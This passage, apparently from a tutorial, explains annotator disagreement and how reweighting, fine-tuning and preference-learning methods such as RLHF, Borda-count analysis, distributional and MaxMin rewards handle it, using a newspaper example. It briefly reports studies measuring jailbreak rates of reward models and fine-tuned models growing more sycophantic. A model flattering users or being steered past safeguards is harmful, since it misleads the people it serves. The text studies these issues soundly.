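| Unbalanced, twelve votes | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each included twice |

With unbalanced panels, errors in the predicted share of "offensive" votes grew with β. The model trained on the adjusted panel did about as well as the one trained on the representative panel.

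The expected share is too low by β/3 in the nine-vote panel and β/2 in the unbalanced twelve-vote panel, except for tweets near 0% or 100%. At the largest β, these errors are 10 and 15 points. Errors of this size matter for every predicted share but change the majority label only for tweets just above 50%, which is why calibration suffered but accuracy did not. The correction was also easier than in the ten-vote example, because the adjusted panel's twelve votes are equivalent to eight.

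PAIR brought no clear gain for hate speech. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to its rarity, as only 16.7% of the labels recorded it. Their simulation design is another likely reason. If nobody originally called a tweet hateful and β is 20 points, the share of hate speech labels stays at 0% for the less sensitive annotator type and rises to 20% for the more sensitive type. The expected share is then 10% for the representative panel and 5% to 7% for the unbalanced ones. The score appears to compare predictions with the original share, here 0%, which would favour the unbalanced panels. On tweets with original shares between 40% and 60%, where this can't happen, the results suggested that PAIR did help with hate speech.

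### Fine-tuning on the target group

Reweighting uses only votes the project already has. Fine-tuning takes a model trained on the source group and continues training it on a small sample from the target group. In *Cost-Efficient Subjective Task Annotation and Modeling through Few-Shot Annotator Adaptation*, Golazizian, Salkhordeh Ziabari and colleagues (2024) adapt a model to new annotators from a few labels each, and report smaller differences in performance between annotators. But adding new annotators' labels to the training data lowered F1 on two of the datasets that Lo and colleagues tested.

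Fine-tuning can correct differences that weights can't. If no group A annotator objects to a phrase that most of group B finds insulting, a few dozen labels from B could teach the model to treat the phrase as insulting. The newspaper should set aside some of the comments B labelled for testing, and compare the fine-tuned model with one trained on B's labels alone.

If the target group differs from comment to comment, the system also has to identify whose judgement is relevant. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) built a model that predicts which group a text targets, then predicts how members of that group would rate it, even when few annotators belong to the group. It was 22% better than the baseline at predicting individual ratings.

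### When correction fails

If the panel has no members of group B, the weight for B would be 0.6 divided by zero, and there are no votes to copy. Choosing annotators better doesn't solve this either. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024) reports that the success of its method for selecting annotators depends on a large and diverse pool. Matching newcomers to known annotators has the same limit, because the best match in a pool of non-residents may still be a poor match for a resident.

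Weights also fail when the recorded traits don't explain the disagreement. Suppose the newspaper knows its annotators' ages but not where they live. Half the panel is under 40, compared with 30% of the target population, so younger people get a weight of 0.6 and older people 1.4. If both age groups have the same mix of residents and non-residents, and age makes no difference, the expected share stays at 38%. The effective sample size falls from 10 to 8.6, which makes the estimate less precise. Eckman and colleagues point out that annotators sometimes give false information about themselves, and that good population figures may not exist for the traits that matter.

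Weighting by the right trait may still not be enough, because it assumes that the two people from group B judge comments as the rest of B would. The only residents of the estate who sign up for annotation work might be students who moved in last year. If so, giving their votes six times the weight of a non-resident's amplifies any error in how they represent the estate.

Finally, people may disagree about who the target population is. Group B might make up 20% of the newspaper's readers, 60% of the people who read the page about the estate, and everyone the comment mocks. The share who find the comment offensive would be 38%, 54% or 70%. With a threshold of 50%, the newspaper would publish the comment under the first definition and remove it under the other two.

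## Rater disagreement in preference learning for language models

Chatbot developers usually collect human judgements by showing a rater two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They then train a language model to write answers that raters would pick, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters disagree about answers just as annotators disagree about labels, but in RLHF the combined judgement also shapes what the model writes. Suppose the newspaper builds a chatbot for readers' questions and asks residents and non-residents to compare its answers.

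### From choices to a reward

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two answers' rewards into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises −ln P for the choices raters made, which is ordinary cross-entropy with two labels. The probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change them.

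In the second stage, the developer trains the language model to write answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its starting version, the reference model. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the best solution gives each answer the probability

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · e^(r(a)/λ)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common shortcut, fits this solution to the choices without training a separate reward model.

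Suppose that 90% of residents prefer answer a to answer b, but only 10% of non-residents do. Separate reward models for the two groups would learn reward differences between a and b of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 and −2.2. If residents make 60% of the choices, the pooled share preferring a is 0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.1 = 58%, and a single reward model learns a difference of 0.32, a slight preference that neither group has. If each group made half the choices, the difference would be 0, as if everyone were indifferent between the answers. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result of pooling as the reward of a "mythical user".

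The 58% figure is a correct prediction of the next rater's choice, but the second stage doesn't preserve it. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and λ is 1, the trained chatbot gives answer a 58% of the time. If λ is 0.1, the odds become e^3.2, or about 25 to 1, and the chatbot gives answer a 96% of the time.

### Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard preference learning on pooled judgements ranks answers by Borda count when raters' choices depend on hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects those choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all possible answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, a fully flexible reward model and pairs of answers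 drawn uniformly at random.

The main step is short. At the minimum of the loss, the slope with respect to each answer's reward is zero, which means that its predicted wins equal its actual wins:

Σ P(a preferred to b) = Σ p(a, b)

Here p(a, b) is the actual share of raters who prefer a to b, with p(a, a) = ½. Both sums run over all answers b. The right-hand side is the Borda count of a times the number of answers. The left-hand side increases with r(a), so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

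Suppose a reader asks a chatbot about a new bus line, and the chatbot can give three answers. The table shows how much each group values each answer, from 0 to 10. Everyone picks whichever of two answers they value more.

| Answer | Residents (60%) | Non-residents (40%) | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes and fares | 10 | 3 | 7.2 | 0.57 |
| Overview of the plan | 4 | 6 | 4.8 | 0.63 |
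| History of the dispute | 0 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.30 |

Routes and fares wins 60% of its comparisons with each alternative, so its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.57. The overview wins 40% of its comparisons with routes and fares and all of its comparisons with the history, so its count is (0.5 + 0.4 + 1) / 3 = 0.63. The pooled reward therefore ranks the overview first, although routes and fares has the highest average value and wins a majority against each alternative. The fitted rewards are 0.31 for the overview, 0 for routes and fares, and −1.24 for the history. Under these rewards, the predicted share of raters who prefer routes and fares to the overview is 42%, but the actual share is 60%. Routes and fares would have ranked first if the history had been left out of the comparison.

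Average value is hard to recover because a choice doesn't show how strongly the rater feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such choices can always find the ranking by average value. Their example is a chatbot for college applicants whose mostly high-income users slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The pooled reward discourages mentioning the grant, which greatly harms the students who need it. Numerical ratings would solve this if raters used the scale in the same way, but they warn that favouring whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too. They also find that the pooled reward usually ranks answers correctly if disagreement is equally spread around every answer's average value.

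Gölz and colleagues make a less pessimistic assumption, that people choose more consistently when they care more. They measure an alignment method by its distortion, the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case. Values run from 0 to 1, and β measures how closely choices follow them. With one choice per person, every method has a distortion of at least

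(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

When β is 5, this is 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best average value. Standard RLHF can do much worse. Its distortion can grow exponentially in β when the penalty keeps the model close to its reference. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average, stays close to the best possible guarantee. Without the penalty, Nash learning would choose routes and fares in the bus example. These are worst-case results, so they don't measure how much value a typical chatbot loses.

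### Rewards that represent disagreement

The alternative that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicts a distribution of rewards for each answer. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ²(a) + σ²(b)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that some raters love and others hate should get a large variance. Another version gives a probability to each of several possible reward values.

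They tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward model's input didn't include which criterion applied. The "jailbreak rate" is how often the model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
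|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness choices only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness choices only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single reward | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distribution over several values | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, judged by its lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution reduced the jailbreak rate only when combined with a cautious decision rule, which scores each answer near the bottom of its distribution. The hidden difference was between two sets of instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can represent two communities.

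*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) instead looks after the worst-off group. With a reward r_g for each group g, it chooses the language model that achieves

max over π of min over g of (average r_g under π)

In the bus example, the best policy gives routes and fares 22% of the time and the overview 78%. Both groups then get an average value of 5.3. If the chatbot always gave routes and fares, the groups would get 10 and 3, and the average over all raters would be 7.2.

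This calculation needs rewards that are comparable between groups, and choices alone don't provide that, so someone has to set the zero point of each group's scale. For example, adding 10 to all the residents' rewards would leave the fit to their choices unchanged but make the non-residents the worst-off group under every policy.

Group-wise methods also need to know which group each rater belongs to. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid this by training a small set of weighted reward functions. For each pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that rank the first answer higher should match the share of raters who prefer it. Two functions with weights of 60% and 40% would match every share in the bus example. A number of functions proportional to 1/ε is enough to keep the average squared error below ε. In their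 experiments, such sets beat the best possible single reward that always predicts a unanimous choice. This is a weak baseline, since an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict a 60/40 split.

Matching the share of raters who prefer each answer in a pair doesn't reveal the groups behind those shares. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50/50. The same happens in a second population where half rank them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A. Nobody in the first population ranks B first, but half of the second does. A researcher can tell the two populations apart only if the choices are linked to raters.

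Recent results from such methods are mixed. *PrefMoE* (2026), which combines several specialised reward models, maintained its performance as the number of annotators rose from 10 to 100, while a single-encoder model got worse. However, the tasks were simulated control problems. *PEBS* (2026) adjusts a shared reward for each rater by partial pooling. This adjustment made predictions worse for two of three Llama-based models and had no clear effect for the third.

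### Preference datasets with rater identities

Until recently, few public datasets linked each choice to the rater who made it. The table compares HH-RLHF with two datasets that do, using figures from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025).

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
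| Choices linked to raters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

In PRISM, each rater wrote their own prompts, so two groups' choices may differ because they asked about different things. Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues collected in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, avoids this problem where raters judged the same prompts. *PLURAL* (2026) is a newer multi-country dataset with about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil.

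Knowing who gave a rating doesn't reveal whether it reflects judgement or error. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which a rater scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The largest gap was 90 points. They searched for large gaps, so these cases show that such instability exists but not how common it is.

A preference dataset can also miss disagreement if the answers offered to raters are too similar. If every answer to a grieving user is secular, raters who would prefer a religious one cannot choose it. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their choices with the answers of 21 language models. The models' English answers matched the values of only 41% of people. Only 15% of four-answer sets sampled in the usual way included an answer with traditional values.

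Asking a single model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. Zhang and colleagues then relabelled PRISM's prompts with an AI judge that always favoured one kind of value, such as traditional or secular. Models fine-tuned on the usual answers barely moved towards the chosen value, while those fine-tuned on the diverse answers beat the original model in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The experiment shows that diverse answers make a preference easier to learn, but because the same AI judge labelled the data and scored the models, it doesn't show whether people preferred the resulting models.

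Diverse sampling makes the answers in a set dependent on each other, and Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can then be unlimited. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show that Community Alignment has this problem.

### Training on different raters

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of raters changes a model's behaviour. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts, and fine-tuned seven language models with DPO on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers from 0 to 1.

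| Training raters | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women instead of men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals instead of conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences are statistically significant but small. Ali and colleagues did not train separate models for the two countries, and country did not significantly predict any of the five kinds of rating. The scores show that the models behave differently, but not whether women would prefer the model trained on women's ratings.

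How they combined ratings had a larger effect. About three raters scored each answer on a five-point scale. The table shows how much training on toxicity ratings lowered toxicity compared with the original models.

| Training ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
| Mean rating, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

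Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement makes models safer, since using all ratings reduced toxicity by 53% more than using majority ratings. But averaging the ratings also discards the disagreement, and it achieved 85% of the improvement that using all ratings did. A likelier explanation is that majority voting works badly here. Three people choosing among five ratings will often all differ, and majority voting then picks one of their ratings at random, which may be why it did little better than using one rater. The number of ratings also varied between the methods, and Ali and colleagues don't report equalising it. The unanimous set must have been small, because raters disagreed in 85% of cases.

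Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, changed the mix of raters in PRISM to resemble the adult population of the United States. They trained one model on all 1,394 usable raters, another on a demographically balanced panel of 145, and a third on all raters, weighted by their chance of selection for such a panel. GPT-5.2 then compared the models' answers using 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write. At the largest model size, 8 billion parameters, the balanced-panel model beat the model trained on all raters without weighting in 61.8% of comparisons, and the weighted model beat that same unweighted model in 52.0%.

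The second figure is probably the better estimate of what representativeness adds. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted objective equals the average objective over all the panels their lottery could draw, so if demographic balance explained the first result, weighting should have produced a similar one. The difference may come from the particular panel or from training about ten times as often on each of its choices. Shortening the training did not change the ranking, but the main comparison doesn't include a randomly chosen panel of 145, which would show how much the balancing mattered.

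*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence from people. It brought back 530 of PRISM's raters two years later, and each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. One model had learned from everyone's pooled choices. Another had also learned an embedding for each person from that person's own choices.

| Model | Chosen as best first answer | Rating compared with original model (0–100 scale) |
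|---|---|---|
| Personal embedding | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled choices | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Personal information in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Three quarters of the gain in ratings came from pooled training, and personal embeddings added only 1.5 points. The median PRISM rater made 19 comparisons between answers that were often similar, so the model had little information about each person. The small gain from personal embeddings therefore doesn't show that people want nearly the same thing.

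### Testing a reward model on other raters

*TIGER* (2026) trains reward models on different raters' scores for research ideas, then tests them on the same rater's preferences, a comparison that most studies of annotator groups lack. When the raters were language models, the reward model trained on that rater's own scores ordered 9.0 percentage points more pairs correctly than one trained on another rater's scores in one test, and 8.4 points more in a second. The ideas and input format were the same within each comparison, so most of this gap comes from the change of rater. However, AI raters may be more consistent than people, and two groups of people might differ less than two individual raters.

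For human populations, the evidence is less direct. *CRISP* (2026) cites several studies in which reward models with strong general scores did not reliably carry over to other languages or cultural preferences. As with hate-speech models, when the language changes, it is hard to tell a difference in preferences from a model's poor grasp of the language. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models with survey answers from different social groups and found that the models tended to favour the same groups' opinions. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67 on one set of American survey questions. Switching to another off-the-shelf reward model may therefore do little for a group whose opinions the first one reflects poorly.

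### One reward or several

The newspaper may want one chatbot for everybody because it can test a single system thoroughly and take responsibility for its answers. That is a good reason to deploy one model, but the model could still learn from several rewards. It could try to satisfy the worst-off group or, as Halpern and colleagues suggest, present several views in one answer. Defenders of a shared reward can reply that the extra work may bring little benefit, as Kirk and colleagues found for personal embeddings.

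Safety is a better argument for a common standard, because whether a chatbot helps someone build a weapon shouldn't depend on whose ratings it was trained on. But the jailbreak results show that a single reward is a poor way to enforce a safety rule, because a harmful answer can score high enough on helpfulness to outweigh the harm. A developer can keep a shared safety rule as a separate reward or filter, and let groups differ on everything else.

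Using several rewards could also make manipulation easier. If a method protects the worst-off group, a few raters who pretend to hate every answer but one could impose that answer on everyone. A pooled reward is vulnerable too, since raters can benefit from ranking dishonestly under Borda count. In the bus example, if slightly more than a third of residents falsely ranked the history above the overview, routes and fares would come first. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove extreme reward functions while reducing calibration by only a limited amount. But they count a reward function as extreme if it disagrees with the population, so the procedure could remove an honest minority along with the manipulators.

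The main objection to a shared reward is that it can fail to reflect a minority's strong needs, as in the Pell Grant example. Prompts often reveal what people need, which partly answers this objection. Students who mention money worries may mostly want information about grants, and a pooled model can learn this without knowing who they are. Kirk and colleagues point out that pooled training can adapt to users in this way. But it can't do this when people with opposite needs ask the same question in the same words.

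### Lessons from classification

As with labels, collecting more choices from unrepresentative raters does not remove the bias in the result, and a fair test of transfer needs a model trained on the target group.

General strictness matters less when raters choose between answers than when they score them. If R5 would score every answer a point lower than everyone else, R5 would still make the same choices. Raters still differ in how they read particular answers, and they still make momentary errors. Strictness becomes a problem again if the developer builds pairs from different people's ratings, because a good answer scored by a strict rater can then lose to a poor answer scored by a lenient one.

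Classifiers and reward models differ most in the effect of an error. A classifier that predicts 55% instead of 50% is off by five points, and the loss from acting on that prediction is limited. In a reward model, the same mistake is a reward difference of 0.2. With λ at 0.1, that difference multiplies the odds of the overrated answer by e², or 7.4, so the chatbot gives that answer 88% of the time instead of 50%.

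Optimisation also favours answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose 100 answers are equally good, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. On average, the model will overrate the answer with the highest reward by 0.5. An error that is harmless on a typical answer can therefore determine which answer the chatbot learns to give.

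Habits that raters share are more harmful than independent mistakes, because more data doesn't remove them. In Kirk and colleagues' study, each extra 100 characters in a first answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds of that answer being chosen, and both fine-tuned models wrote longer answers than the original model. An AI grader also scored the fine-tuned models 0.5 points higher on a ten-point scale for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises a similar concern that changes in raters' state while they work could shift many choices in the same direction.

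Good accuracy on held-out choices is therefore less reassuring for a reward model than for a classifier. Those choices compare answers from older models, while the trained chatbot writes new answers that the reward model may overrate. The newspaper would need to ask residents and non-residents who took no part in the training to compare the trained chatbot's answers with the original's, and report each group's results separately.
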